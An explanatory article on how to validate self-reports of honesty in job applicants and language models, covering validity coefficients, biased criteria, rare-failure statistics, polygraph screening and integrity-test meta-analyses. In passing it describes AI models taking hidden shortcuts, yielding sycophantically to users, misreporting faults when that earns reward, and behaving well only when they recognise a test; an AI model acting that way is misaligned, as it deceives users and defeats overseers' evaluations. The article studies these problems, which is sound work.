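# Validating Self-Reports of Honesty and Reliability When Failures Are Rarely Observed

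## What it means to validate a self-report of honesty

A self-report measure is a questionnaire, rating or direct question in which a person or an AI system describes its own conduct or tendencies. Psychologists have long given such measures to people, and AI researchers now put similar questions to language models. Validating a self-report measure means finding out whether the answers correspond to what the respondent does. This is unusually hard for honesty and dependability because failures such as theft, deception and serious error are rare, hidden or both.

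A woman applying for a job in a shop's cash office ticks "no" on a form to the question of whether she would ever deceive an employer. The shop is also considering using a language model to answer customers' letters, so a member of staff types in the same question, and the model also answers no. Nobody has caught either of them deceiving anyone. That clean record is consistent with an honest respondent, but also with a dishonest one who has not yet had occasion to deceive or whom nobody was watching.

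The manager could ring the applicant's previous employers, leave too much money in the till and see whether she reports it, or hire her and check the books after a year. Staff could send the model a few thousand invented customer letters where a small lie would please the customer, and read its replies. Any of these would supply a criterion, the outside measure of behaviour that researchers check a self-report against.

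A language model is a program trained on a very large body of text to produce text in reply to text. The prompt is the text that a user or developer supplies, and the context is all the material the model is given to work from when it replies, including the earlier part of the conversation. Developers can change a model's behaviour by fine-tuning it, which means training it further on a smaller set of chosen examples. In a behavioural evaluation, researchers put a model in a situation and score what it does, regardless of what it has said about itself.

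### The validity coefficient

Cronbach and Meehl (1955), in *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*, describe the usual routine. The investigator gives the test, obtains an independent criterion measure on the same subjects and computes a correlation. That correlation is the validity coefficient:

r = cov(X, Y) / (s_X × s_Y)

X is the self-report score, Y is the criterion score, cov is their covariance, and s is a standard deviation. The coefficient ranges from −1 to +1, where 0 means no linear relation, and its square is the share of variation the two measures have in common.

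A validity coefficient describes how a questionnaire performs across a range of cases, so neither a single applicant nor a single model has one on its own. Studies of models get that range in different ways. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (Contreras, 2026) correlates scores across models, which bears on whether a buyer could use self-reports to choose between them. *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs* (Kocielnik, Han and colleagues, 2026) computes a separate correlation for each of 11 models, using about 54 runs per model with different settings, to test whether a model's answers and conduct shift together.

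Cronbach and Meehl call validity predictive if the criterion is measured some time after the test, and concurrent if the two are measured at about the same time. The shop wants predictive validity. A concurrent study of cashiers already on the payroll would be quicker, but it would leave out everyone the shop turned away or dismissed, and current employees have different reasons to look good than applicants do.

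For a model, the time between a self-report and a test of behaviour matters less than whether the two share a context. If the self-report is still in the conversation when the test begins, the model may act in line with it simply by matching the earlier text. Kocielnik and colleagues therefore run the comparison both within one conversation and across separate ones. They regard separate conversations as the test that matters for deployment, where a model's statements about itself and its later behaviour rarely share a context.

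### Traits, forecasts and accounts of past acts

A self-report can be a claim about a general trait ("I am honest"), a forecast ("I would give way in 10% of cases"), or an account of a past act ("I broke the rule just now"). Each needs a different kind of check.

The trait claim is the loosest because it names no situation or frequency, so a single lie does not refute it. *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs* (2026) describes how a model might report a tendency to recommend putting the other person's perspective first, then advise against it when that person's opinion is plainly harmful. The mismatch does not show that the self-description was wrong. Trait claims also predict particular acts poorly in people. Kocielnik and colleagues cite correlations that rarely exceed about .20 between broad personality traits and specific behaviours, against about .47 for stated intentions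 to do a specific thing. One of their broad items is "I see myself as someone who is cautious", and the specific one is "When making risky decisions in this card game, I intend to flip cards carefully."

A forecast is more specific than a stated intention because it includes a number. Suppose a model predicts that it would drop a correct statement in 10% of cases when a user objects. (This is a form of sycophancy, which means agreeing with or flattering a user at the expense of accuracy or sound judgement.) Researchers can stage 200 objections to correct statements and expect the model to give way about 20 times. If it gives way 60 times, they can conclude that the forecast is wrong without comparing the model to any other.

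A validity coefficient can fail to detect that forecasts are consistently too low. Suppose three models forecast failure rates of 1%, 2% and 3%, then fail in 10%, 20% and 30% of trials. The correlation is a perfect 1.0, but every forecast is too low by a factor of ten. This is an extreme case of leniency, which means rating oneself more favourably than the facts warrant. Validating forecasts therefore requires comparing the stated rates directly with the observed rates, which takes far more trials when failures are very rare.

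One good record can settle a question about a past act, such as whether the cash-office worker took the twenty pounds. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes an early method that trains models to report when they have broken instructions or taken unintended shortcuts. These reports are useful because a model can take a shortcut and still deliver a result that looks correct, so someone who reads only the result would not know. Accurate reports of what a model has done would not show that its forecasts are reliable, because describing what it has just done is a different task from predicting what it would do in circumstances that have not come up.

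### The criterion one wants and the criterion one has

During the Second World War, psychologists helping the United States Army Air Forces choose aircrew soon found that measuring success on the job was harder than devising selection tests. In *Problems and Techniques*, Thorndike (1947) calls the final goal of selection the ultimate criterion. For a bombardier, this would be dropping bombs on the target with the greatest precision under combat conditions. Thorndike writes that ultimate criteria are "rarely, if ever, available" because they are distant in time and place, affected by other influences, and hard to quantify. Researchers therefore use measures that are available sooner. The earliest is an immediate criterion, such as whether a cadet passes primary flight training. Intermediate criteria, such as gunnery scores or an officer's ratings, come later. Thorndike counts even ratings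 made in the combat theatre as intermediate, since the purpose was to find men who would perform well rather than men whom their superiors would rate well.

The ultimate criterion is whether the applicant ever deceives her employer on the job, seen or unseen, and whether the model deceives customers in real use, including in the letters nobody checks. The tests using the till with too much money in it and the invented letters provide proxy criteria, which are more easily observed behaviours that stand in for the rare behaviour that matters.

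The wartime tests showed how far apart the two can be. The National Research Council's *Performance Assessment for the Workplace* (1991) recounts that the Army Air Forces sent 1,311 applicants into pilot training regardless of their scores. All of those in the lowest of nine score bands failed to complete the course, compared with 23.9% of those in the highest, so the tests predicted completion of training well. Navy psychologists then looked for a combat criterion. They asked 2,872 experienced pilots in the Pacific to name two men they would gladly fly beside and two they would not want beside them. None of the tests predicted these nominations to any marked degree, and the Army's own combat studies had the same result. The tests may still have had some value for combat, because nominations are only a stand-in for fighting skill, and the men who reached combat had all completed training,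 so they differed less from one another than the original applicants had. But the tests' success at predicting training results was not evidence that they predicted combat performance.

In *The Theory and Classification of Criterion Bias*, Brogden and Taylor (1950) sort such faults into four categories, two of which recur throughout research on honesty. Criterion deficiency is the part of the behaviour that the criterion fails to capture. For example, a shop's theft records include only the thefts that somebody noticed. Criterion contamination is variation in the criterion that comes from something other than the behaviour. SIOP's *Criterion Theory and Development* (2024), a teaching text from the American society for industrial and organizational psychology, gives the example of a supervisor who learns an employee's test score before rating her work, so that the score influences the rating.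 The other two categories concern scoring. One is units of unequal size, and the other is bad weighting when several elements are combined into one total, as when a misconduct score counts so many late arrivals that they outweigh the thefts.

Contamination of a criterion is more dangerous than random error. Thorndike points out that random error only weakens the criterion's correlations, and a larger sample can make up for much of that. Contamination is systematic variation that is irrelevant to what the criterion should measure, and it can produce a strong, repeatable correlation that is spurious. His example is a vocabulary test that predicts grades in gunnery school well but has no value for picking good gunners in combat. An honesty questionnaire validated against respondents' own admissions has the same problem. People who want to look good will shade their answers on both, which is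 enough to make the two agree.

### When no criterion is good enough

Sometimes the criterion is no better a measure than the test it is supposed to validate. Thorndike mentions a gunnery sighting test that some observers considered about as close to combat firing as anything in the training course, and he thought it futile to "validate" that test against course results. Cronbach and Meehl developed a general method for such cases. They define a construct as an attribute that researchers postulate to explain test performance, and they hold that construct validation is necessary whenever no available criterion is entirely adequate.

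Cronbach and Meehl illustrate construct validation with an imaginary test, X, that correlates .50 with how much a student's palms sweat when he is told he has failed an examination. That correlation is enough to justify using X to predict sweating, but claiming that X measures proneness to anxiety requires more evidence, because X might measure academic ambition instead. X also correlates .45 with fraternity brothers' ratings of tenseness and .55 with the loss of intellectual efficiency under painful shocks, and hardly at all with social class or vocational aims. These results fit anxiety better than ambition. Cronbach and Meehl use the term "nomological network" for the system of lawlike statements that relates a construct to other constructs and to observable facts. Evidence for the test is evidence that its scores behave as the network predicts.

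An honesty questionnaire would need a network of this kind. High scorers should return excess change more often, acquaintances should rate them as more truthful, and people convicted of fraud should score lower on average. Each of these facts is distinct from honesty, and none should match the scores too closely. The scores of people with and without fraud convictions should overlap, since some frauds go undetected and some offenders reform.

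Cronbach and Meehl also show how to set rough limits on how much of a score reflects the construct. Their example is a test of creativity, but the same numbers work for honesty. Suppose that honesty scores correlate .40 with a measure of the wish to impress, which by definition has nothing to do with honesty. Squaring .40 gives .16, so at least 16% of the consistent variation in scores is irrelevant and at most 84% reflects honesty. Suppose the scores also correlate .60 with conduct in a staged cheating test. Squaring .60 gives a lower limit of 36% for the share that reflects honesty. This lower limit is tentative, because a person keen to impress may also behave better in front of an experimenter.

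The method had opponents from the start. Anne Anastasi, whom Cronbach and Meehl quote, held that to claim a test measures anything beyond its specific criterion is "pure speculation". They reply that an inference from a pattern of correlations is not speculation if the network is tied to observable facts and its steps are public, and that nobody can maintain a claim against repeated negative results. But the seller of an honesty questionnaire can always blame the criterion when a predicted correlation fails to appear because, as Cronbach and Meehl concede, the failure alone does not show whether the test, the other measure or the theory is at fault.

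Agreement among the questionnaire's items is a poor substitute for any of this, because a respondent who gives the same flattering account every time will look consistent. Contreras gave 300 items to 25 models, 30 times each, and obtained highly stable scores, with internal consistency of at least .93 on a scale where 1 is perfect. The scores' average correlation with human ratings of the same models' behaviour was .09, with a confidence interval that included zero.

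Psychologists use "reliability" to mean how far a measure gives the same result when repeated. From here on, we call that "measurement consistency" and use "reliability" only for dependable performance by a person or model, as in "a reliable employee".

### Asking a liar about lying

Dishonesty includes a readiness to give false answers, so the trait can distort a person's self-report of it. Shyness, by contrast, gives a person no special reason to answer a shyness questionnaire falsely. An honest job applicant would answer "no" when asked about stealing, but so would a thief who wanted the job.

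One line of probability shows how little such an answer may be worth. After a "no", the odds that the respondent is honest are the earlier odds multiplied by

P("no" | honest) / P("no" | dishonest)

Suppose that 98% of honest applicants and 95% of dishonest ones tick "no". Honest applicants are then only about 1.03 times as likely to give that answer, so the manager learns almost nothing from it. A "yes" is more informative, because dishonest applicants give it two and a half times as often (5% against 2%). For this reason, admissions are generally more informative than denials, unless something rewards false admissions.

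Validation is still possible despite this circularity. A questionnaire can work if dishonest people answer differently from honest people even though they want to appear honest, and the integrity tests that employers use depend on this. Researchers can check whether it happens by comparing the answers with a criterion outside the respondent's control. If the criterion is another self-report, the motive to appear honest distorts both sides of the comparison. Staged tests can also mislead if a dishonest respondent recognises them and behaves well during them. Researchers can at least measure how much the motive changes the answers. Cronbach and Meehl cite experiments that gave a test under the instruction to tell the truth and again under the instruction to look good to an employer. A large difference between the two results limits what anyone can infer from a score about typical behaviour.

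A language model can describe itself falsely without any motive for doing so. Contreras suggests that the later stages of training lead models to describe themselves as coherent and helpful assistants without making their behaviour match. The model's "no" in the shop's test could be false for this reason, without being a lie.

Training can also give a model something closer to a motive for misreporting, if hiding a fault earns reward. OpenAI's confession method is meant to remove that reward. The ML Safety Newsletter's *Training LLMs for Honesty via Confessions* describes a set-up in which GPT-5 performs a task and then reports whether it complied with OpenAI's safety policy. Boaz Barak and three colleagues at OpenAI, quoted by Willison (2026), compare the arrangement to an anonymous tip line. The confession is rewarded only for honesty, and the model keeps any reward it gained by misbehaving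 in the task. They hypothesize that this will produce honest confessions, and the way to test it is to compare the confessions with a separate record of what the model did.

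## How rare failures limit a validity estimate

A separate record can validate self-reports only if it contains some failures. A retail chain with thousands of cashiers may find only a handful of thieves in its records, because few cashiers steal and the records miss most of those who do. Both facts lower the validity coefficient, however good the questionnaire is. Other faults in the evidence raise it, and fairly simple algebra gives the size of each effect.

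### Undetected cases

Suppose that 2% of the cashiers steal. Every cashier has filled in a questionnaire on which a higher score means more dishonesty, and the thieves average one standard deviation above the rest. If the spread of scores is the same in both groups, the correlation between the score and being a thief is

r = g × √(p(1 − p)) / √(1 + g² × p(1 − p))

Here p is the share of cashiers who steal and g is the gap between the two groups' average scores, in standard deviations. With p = .02 and g = 1, r is about .14. If half of the cashiers stole, the same gap would give .45. A coefficient of .14 can therefore come from a questionnaire that separates thieves from others moderately well. Even if every thief scored above every honest cashier, r would be only .35 with 2% stealing and scores that followed a bell curve.

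Those figures assume that the chain knows who stole. Now suppose that its books identify a share d of the thieves, at random, and never blame an honest cashier. The covariance between score and criterion shrinks to d times its former size. The criterion's standard deviation also shrinks, from √(p(1 − p)) to √(pd(1 − pd)), which makes up for part of the loss. Dividing one change by the other gives

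r(recorded) = r(true) × √(d(1 − p) / (1 − pd))

If the books reveal one thief in ten, the multiplier is .31 and the correlation falls from .14 to about .04. A study then needs about 4,200 cashiers to have an 80% chance of detecting the correlation at the usual 5% significance level, compared with about 400 if the books revealed every thief. Among the 4,200 there would be 84 thieves, and the books would reveal about eight of them, so the result would depend on how those eight filled in a form.

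Researchers who compare language models usually have far fewer cases than that. With 25 models, the number Contreras tested, a study has at least an 80% chance of detecting a correlation only if the correlation is about .54 or higher.

Records can also blame the innocent. If the books wrongly accuse a share f of the honest cashiers, the multiplier becomes

(d − f) × √(p(1 − p) / (q(1 − q)))

where q = pd + (1 − p)f is the share of all cashiers whom the books accuse. Even if f is only one in a thousand, a third of the accused are innocent. The correlation drops to about .035, and the study needs about 6,300 cashiers.

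All of this assumes that the recorded thieves answered the questionnaire much as the other thieves did, but careless thieves might be both easier to catch and franker on a form. If the recorded thieves scored an average of two standard deviations above everyone else, the correlation with recorded theft would be about .09, twice the earlier figure, and the questionnaire would partly be predicting who gets caught.

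An employer who knew p and d could work backwards to the true correlation, but in practice nobody knows either number. The National Research Council's *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003), a review of lie-detector tests for the US government, concedes that the true base rate is never known in any kind of screening, although one can put rough limits on it. At the time, the FBI had caught one major spy among perhaps 100,000 agents in its history. That is the rate of detected spying (pd in the notation above), so it gives only a lower limit for p. The council's upper limit was loose. It thought the rate of major threats in the nation's security agencies was "almost certainly far less than 1 percent".

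### A bias that both measures share

Contamination can push the coefficient the other way. Suppose the chain gives up on its books and asks the cashiers how much they have taken. The wish to look good then affects both the questionnaire scores and the admissions. If that wish is unrelated to honesty and the remaining errors are random, the two measures correlate at

r = (a₁ × a₂ × r(true)) + (b₁ × b₂)

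A loading is the correlation between a measure and something that influences it. The loadings of the questionnaire and the admissions on what they should measure are a₁ and a₂, and their loadings on the wish to look good are b₁ and b₂. Cashiers who want to look good give lower answers on both measures, so b₁ and b₂ are negative and their product is positive.

Suppose the disposition behind the questionnaire correlates .15 with actual theft, and both measures load .8 on what they should measure and −.55 on the wish to look good. The true relationship contributes .8 × .8 × .15, or about .10, to the observed correlation. The shared bias adds (−.55) × (−.55), or about .30. The chain would observe a correlation of about .40, three quarters of it due to bias. If the bias affected only one measure, it would add nothing, and the chain would observe about .10.

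Studies of integrity tests have reported higher coefficients against admissions than against records. The arithmetic shows that a shared bias could produce such a gap, but so could undetected theft without any bias. Suppose that 20% of cashiers take something in a year, that the questionnaire truly correlates .40 with doing so, and that cashiers admit their thefts accurately. If only one thief in six appears in the records, the questionnaire's correlation with the records is .15. A researcher who finds .40 against admissions and .15 against records therefore can't tell from those figures alone whether bias inflated the first or missed thefts lowered the second.

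More data of the same kind cannot show whether shared bias or undetected theft explains the gap, but a different questionnaire might. Suppose the chain also asks cashiers how healthily they eat, and the wish to look good affects these answers as strongly as it affects admissions of theft, but the answers are unrelated to theft itself. If shared bias explains the gap, claims of healthy eating should correlate with denials of theft at about .30. If undetected theft explains it, the correlation should be close to zero. This test requires a topic unrelated to honesty, which may be hard to find.

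A criterion can be contaminated even when it isn't another self-report. A polygraph records heart rate and other bodily signs while a person answers questions, and an examiner uses the charts to infer whether the answers are true. The National Research Council found two sources of contamination in studies of real investigations. Some examiners already knew the evidence in the case, so it could affect both their reading of the charts and the verdict. In other cases the examination itself affected the outcome that was then used as the criterion. Many of the studies also lacked a clear, independent way to establish the truth. The council judged that such field studies were highly likely to overstate the polygraph's accuracy. A language model that answers a questionnaire and then grades its own transcripts would raise a similar problem, since any leniency could affect both the answers and the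 grades.

### No failures in n trials

Staged tests avoid some of these difficulties because the researcher sees every trial. But if failures are rare, a test may well produce none. Suppose staff send a model 3,000 invented customer letters and find no lie in any of the replies. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of n clean trials in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest rate that would still leave a 5% chance of a clean run is

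p = 1 − .05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of .05, which is about −3. For the 3,000 letters, the bound is 1 in 1,000, so a model that goes on to answer a million letters a year could tell up to 1,000 lies a year.

This rule of three comes from medicine, where Hanley and Lippman-Hand published it in *If Nothing Goes Wrong, Is Everything All Right?* (1983). Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (1995), recommended it to surgeons reading reports of operations with no complications, provided that n is above 30. At n = 30, the approximation gives 10% and the exact formula gives 9.5%. The rule puts the whole 5% risk of error on one side, whereas a conventional two-sided interval leaves only 2.5% above its upper limit, which raises the bound to about 3.7/n.

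The rule applies to independent trials. If the 3,000 letters are 30 variations on each of 100 templates, and the model treats every variation of a template alike, the staff have effectively run 100 trials and the bound is 3%. The rule also assumes that the staff would notice every lie. If they notice half, the bound doubles to 6/n. The bound covers only letters like the ones in the test, so it does not apply if real customers write about things the staff did not think of.

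A clean record is also weak evidence about a forecast. If the model predicted that it would lie once in 10,000 letters, the 3,000 clean replies would fit that forecast, but a model with a true rate of 1 in 3,000 would still produce a clean run 37% of the time. Testing the forecast properly would take tens of thousands of letters. Comparing models is even harder. If every model has a clean record, the criterion has a standard deviation of zero, and the validity coefficient is undefined because its formula divides by that standard deviation. This happens even if the models' true failure rates differ by a factor of a hundred.

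Some statisticians object to using the 3/n figure as though it were an estimate of risk. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* points out that combining several such bounds compounds their overstatement of risk. Suppose staff test a model for ten kinds of lie, with 300 trials for each, and find none. Each kind has an upper bound of 1%, and adding the ten bounds gives 10%. But the chance of 3,000 clean trials depends on the sum of the ten rates, and the proper 95% bound on that sum is about 1%. Using these bounds as estimates also distorts comparisons. A new model with no failures in 300 trials has a bound of 1%, while an old model with 500 failures in 100,000 trials has a measured rate of 0.5%. A buyer who compared the two numbers would keep the old model, mainly because it had been tested more.

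*The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* presents a Bayesian alternative, which starts with a probability distribution for the failure rate (a prior) based on what is already known and updates it with the clean trials. The choice of prior matters even among those meant to assume nothing, because they give different estimates. After 300 clean trials, a prior that treats all failure rates as equally likely gives an expected rate of 0.33%, while the Jeffreys prior, another common "noninformative" choice, gives 0.17%. A prior based on earlier models that failed about once in 1,000 trials, and given the weight of 1,000 trials, would lower the estimate to 0.08%.

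The paper advises being "candid rather than conservative" by using all the available information and reporting the whole distribution. That makes sense for surgical complications, where earlier patients supply the information. It is harder to apply to honesty, because how often similar people or models deceive is often in dispute. A developer who already trusts its model could choose a prior that largely determines the estimate. The 3/n bound depends only on the trials, so it is worth reporting next to any estimate that relies on a prior.

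### Screening when few people or replies are at fault

A self-report can also serve as a screen. Suppose the model lies in 1 reply in 1,000, and after each letter the staff ask it whether its reply was truthful. It admits 80% of its lies, so the screen's sensitivity is 80%. It correctly reports 95% of its truthful replies as truthful, so the specificity is 95%, and it wrongly confesses to lying in the other 5%.

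If a model lies in 100 of 100,000 replies, it might admit 80 of those lies and also falsely confess to lying in 4,995 (5%) of the 99,900 truthful replies. Only 80 of the 5,075 flagged replies, or 1.6%, would then be lies. An admission multiplies the odds of a lie by 16 (80% divided by 5%), but those odds started at 1 to 999. For half of the flagged replies to be lies at the same sensitivity, the specificity would have to rise from 95% to about 99.92%.

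The National Research Council worked through the same problem for a hypothetical group of 10,000 government employees, ten of them spies. It assumed a polygraph with an accuracy index of 0.90, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. This was generous, because the council had found a median of 0.86 in 52 sets of laboratory data and expected accuracy in real screening to be lower. The examiner can catch more spies by lowering the threshold for failing someone, but more loyal employees will then fail too.

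| Screen | Real cases flagged | Real cases missed | False alarms | Share of flags that are real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model's admissions, 100,000 replies | 80 | 20 | 4,995 | 1.6% |
| Polygraph, low threshold, 10,000 employees | 8 | 2 | 1,598 | 0.5% |
| Polygraph, high threshold, 10,000 employees | 2 | 8 | 39 | 4.9% |

With the high threshold, the polygraph classifies more than 99.5% of the employees correctly but misses eight of the ten spies. A rule that called everybody loyal would be right 99.9% of the time. Meehl and Rosen (1955), in *Antecedent probability and the efficiency of psychometric signs, patterns, or cutting scores*, made it the basic requirement for an efficient psychological test that it lead to more correct decisions than anyone could make from the base rates alone. They complained that the clinical literature almost never reported base rates, so readers could not tell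 whether most published tests met this requirement. According to *Equating Inverse Probabilities in Implicit Personality Judgments*, they also noticed that their colleagues tended to treat a test's sensitivity as if it were its predictive accuracy. In the letters example, that would mean reading "the model admits 80% of its lies" as "80% of its admissions are true".

Counting correct decisions treats every error as equally serious, which is often wrong. The model's admissions produce about 62 false alarms for each lie they reveal. If a false alarm takes a clerk one minute to check and an uncaught lie wastes several hours of the shop's time, the screen is worth using. But an employee who fails a polygraph may lose a career. The council therefore advised agencies that use polygraph screening to treat a failed test only as a reason to investigate further.

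Doctors follow an imperfect screening test with a better one, but the council noted that no better test exists for the polygraph. For the letters, a second check by a human reader with the same 80% sensitivity and 95% specificity would leave 64 real lies and about 250 false alarms, which raises the share of real lies to 20%. That improvement depends on the reader's errors being independent of the model's. Asking the model the same question again might produce the same mistakes. Checking only the flagged replies would also miss the 20 lies that the model denied, and nobody can calculate the model's sensitivity without those.

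A failed test is stronger evidence of deception when the base rate of deception is high. The National Research Council considered a polygraph with an accuracy index of 0.80, set to catch half of the deceivers. Among criminal suspects with a 50% chance of guilt, 81% of those who fail are guilty. Among employees with a base rate of 1 in 1,000, the figure is 0.4%. Across the values the council examined, the base rate affected this percentage more than the test's threshold or accuracy did. A self-report measure that has worked well among suspects, or among models that researchers trained to lie, may therefore be almost useless for identifying rare liars in an ordinary group.

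Flags are also a poor criterion when lying is rare. Suppose a researcher validated another self-report measure against the model's 5,075 admissions, treating each as a lie. With a sensitivity of 80% and a false-alarm rate of 5%, the multiplier for false accusations is .11, so the observed correlation would be only 11% of the new measure's true correlation with lying. The loss is this large because most of the recorded lies never happened.

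### Noise ceilings and the correction for attenuation

Random error in either measure weakens a correlation, an effect that psychologists call attenuation. Charles Spearman, the English psychologist whose correction for it is still in use, set out his approach to such "accidental" errors in *The Proof and Measurement of Association between two things* (1904). In modern notation,

r(observed) = r(true) × √(c₁ × c₂)

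where c₁ and c₂ are the measurement consistencies of the self-report and the criterion, each running from 0 to 1. A perfect predictor has no error of its own, so the best correlation it could reach is √c₂. This is the noise ceiling. If two independent measurements of the same behaviour correlate .50, the ceiling is .71, and a self-report that reaches .60 is doing very well.

Rare failures lower the ceiling on the correlation a study can expect to find between self-reports and observed conduct. Suppose models' true failure rates average 1%, with a standard deviation of half a percentage point, and researchers run 200 trials on each model. Chance alone then makes the observed rates vary by about 0.7 percentage points, which is more than the true rates vary. The ceiling is .58 with 200 trials per model and .91 with 2,000. If failures are ten times rarer, and the differences between models shrink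 in proportion, the ceiling with 200 trials is only .22. A correlation of .20 would then be close to the best possible result, though few studies would include enough models to distinguish it from zero.

Adding more models would not raise that ceiling. In *An Introduction to the theory of statistics*, Udny Yule derives how much errors of observation weaken a correlation and points out that more observations alone do not remove the effect. A larger sample helps researchers detect a weakened correlation, as Thorndike said, but the correlation stays weak. Only better measurement of each person or model restores it, and for failure rates that means more trials for each one.

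Spearman's formula can also correct for undetected thefts. Suppose cameras and stock audits each independently catch one thief in ten. The two records then correlate at d(1 − p)/(1 − pd), which is about .10. Its square root is .31, the factor by which undetected theft shrank the validity coefficient. So a chain with two independent records could correct for missed thefts without knowing how many there were. But if cameras and audits tend to catch the same careless thieves, the two records will correlate too highly and the correction will be too small.

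Researchers correct an observed coefficient for measurement error by dividing it by the square root of each measure's consistency. Which measures they should include depends on what they want to know. A psychologist asking whether honesty as a trait is related to theft can correct for error in both measures. A manager has to use the questionnaire as it is, so only the criterion's error should be corrected. With an observed coefficient of .15, a questionnaire consistency of .70 and a criterion consistency of .50, the psychologist's figure is .25. The manager's is .21, so a seller who quotes .25 to the manager overstates how well the questionnaire predicts theft.

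Spearman (1910) reports that critics of the correction had by then accepted the formula for truly accidental errors, partly because Yule had supplied a simpler proof. They still objected that in psychology a second measurement may not measure quite the same thing as the first, because practice or fatigue has changed the person. Disagreement between the two is then not random error, and the correction is invalid. Honesty tests seem especially open to this problem. An applicant who has seen the questions once may answer more guardedly the second time, and a cashier who was not caught in one audit may steal differently before the next. If researchers treat all such change as error, they will underestimate the consistency and correct too much. An observed correlation of .15 becomes .30 if they estimate the criterion's consistency at .25, but only .19 if the right figure is .64.

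Correcting for attenuation cannot remove shared bias, because the bias is consistent. In the earlier example, where a true correlation of .15 appeared as .40, each measure has a consistency of about .94, of which .30 comes from the wish to look good. The correction turns .40 into .42, which is further from the true value. It can also produce impossible values: an observed .50 with consistencies of .40 and .50 becomes 1.12. This can result from sampling error in a small study, or from errors that were not independent. The correction also does not make a result more certain, since dividing the coefficient by .5 doubles the width of its confidence interval as well.

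### Range restriction

Employers rarely observe the people they reject. If the chain hired only applicants with good questionnaire scores, its cashiers differ less from one another than the applicants did, and the correlation among cashiers will understate how well the questionnaire would sort applicants. The usual correction for selection on the score itself is

r(applicants) = r × u / √(1 + r²(u² − 1))

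where r is the correlation among the cashiers and u is the applicants' standard deviation divided by the cashiers'. If the cashiers' scores are only 60% as spread out as the applicants', then u is 1.67 and an observed .15 becomes .25.

The correction is reasonable if the chain selected on the questionnaire alone, kept the applicants' scores, and wants to estimate validity for future applicants from the same pool. It also assumes that score and theft have the same straight-line relation, with the same scatter, among the people the chain turned away, whom nobody has observed at the till. When the applicants' scores are lost, researchers sometimes use a standard deviation from a test manual, and the result depends heavily on which one they use. If the cashiers' standard deviation is really 90% of the applicants', the correction raises .15 to .17 instead of .25.

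The formula fits language models badly because it assumes selection on the self-report. Developers select on behaviour instead, holding back models that behave badly in testing, which narrows the range of conduct among released models. A researcher can also make the range too wide by mixing convicted thieves with ordinary staff in equal numbers, or deliberately dishonest models with ordinary ones. The one-standard-deviation gap that gave a correlation of .14 in the chain gives .45 in such a sample, so researchers need to correct the higher figure downwards before applying it to the chain.

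Corrections compound when researchers apply more than one. If the observed coefficient is .15, correcting for an assumed criterion consistency of .50 and then for an assumed cashier spread of 60% raises it to .34. The share of variation that the questionnaire appears to explain rises from about 2% to about 12%. With a consistency of .80 and a spread of 90%, the corrected coefficient is only .19. Readers can judge between .34 and .19 only if a study reports the uncorrected coefficient and the evidence for each assumption.

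## Self-reports compared with records and admissions of misconduct

The best-known figures for integrity tests, the questionnaires that employers give to job applicants to predict theft and other misconduct, rely on corrections like these. In *Integrity Testing for Personnel Selection*, Sackett traces the early tests to the polygraph industry of the 1960s and 1970s, when the main aim was to predict theft. Researchers have since compared test scores with company records and employees' admissions, and the scores have matched the admissions far more closely than the records.

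### What the tests contain

An overt integrity test contains direct questions about theft. Applicants say how common they think stealing at work is, how severely employers should punish it, how easy it would be and how honest they are. Some overt tests also include questions about what applicants have stolen. The attitude questions may help identify applicants who lie about past theft, because a thief who denies stealing may still say that everyone does it.

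The purpose of a personality-based test is less obvious. Its items cover traits such as dependability, hostility, thrill-seeking and trouble with authority. Its publisher usually hopes to predict absence, drug use and violence as well as theft.

Sackett also describes conditional reasoning tests, which look like ordinary reasoning problems. One item asks why American cars have become more reliable. An applicant can answer that carmakers used to know less, or that they built cars badly on purpose to sell more repair parts. The second answer suggests a hostile view of other people's motives, which the theory behind the test links to misconduct.

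People score substantially better on overt and personality-based integrity tests when experimenters tell them to fake. Sackett nonetheless reports that the tests keep some validity among real applicants, who have a strong incentive to fake. Conditional reasoning tests resist faking until people work out what the tests are for.

### Records and admissions as criteria

An employer deciding whether to buy a test would learn most from a predictive study of applicants. In such a study, the firm hires without looking at the scores, then checks a year later which new employees it has dismissed for theft, disciplined, or found with money missing from their tills.

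A much quicker method is to give people the test together with questions about what they have taken from employers. All the studies of admissions in the largest early review, *Meta-Analysis of Integrity Tests* (Ones, Viswesvaran and Schmidt, 1992), collected test and admissions at about the same time. The review also notes that publishers treat admissions inconsistently. Some overt tests include them in the score, while others leave them out and use them as the criterion, so the self-report and its criterion can be two parts of the same form.

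Ones and colleagues call everything other than admissions an external criterion. The category includes dismissals for theft, cash shortages and disciplinary records, but also supervisors' ratings of how disruptive someone is. They also separate theft from broad misconduct, which is usually a combined index of offences such as lateness, absence, rule-breaking, drug use and theft.

### Two meta-analyses

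Ones and colleagues conducted a meta-analysis, which pools the results of many studies. They contacted the publishers and developers of the 43 integrity tests then known to be in use in the United States, and gathered 665 validity coefficients from more than 180 studies, technical reports and personal communications. The journal version, *Comprehensive Meta-Analysis of Integrity Test Validities* (1993), reports a total of 576,460 data points.

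The most quoted result from Ones and colleagues is a validity of .41 for predicting supervisors' ratings of job performance, based on 23 coefficients covering 6,674 people who took the test as applicants and were rated later. They corrected for the ratings' measurement consistency, which they put at .52, and for range restriction, since the scores of the people studied were only about 81% as spread out as those of applicants in general. Undoing both corrections gives a raw correlation of about .25, within the .2 to .3 that Sackett gives as typical. A supervisor's rating of someone's overall work is also a poor measure of honesty, since a cashier who steals without being caught may still be quick and pleasant.

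For misconduct, the average validity over 443 coefficients was higher, at .47, but the validities varied widely, with a standard deviation of .37 even after correction. The statistical artefacts that Ones and colleagues could allow for explained only 9% of the variation. The average also depended on the type of criterion: it was .58 against admissions and .32 against external measures.

Some of these figures also include a correction that has a large effect when offences are rare. Ones and colleagues calculated 122 of the coefficients themselves, because the data they had from publishers or authors came without a reported correlation. They then corrected these coefficients for dichotomisation, which means estimating what each would have been if a yes-or-no variable had been measured on a continuous scale. If 5% of staff lose their jobs for theft, correcting for that split alone roughly doubles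 the coefficient. The corrected coefficient estimates how strongly scores correlate with an assumed underlying tendency to steal, so it exaggerates how well they identify the people the firm dismissed.

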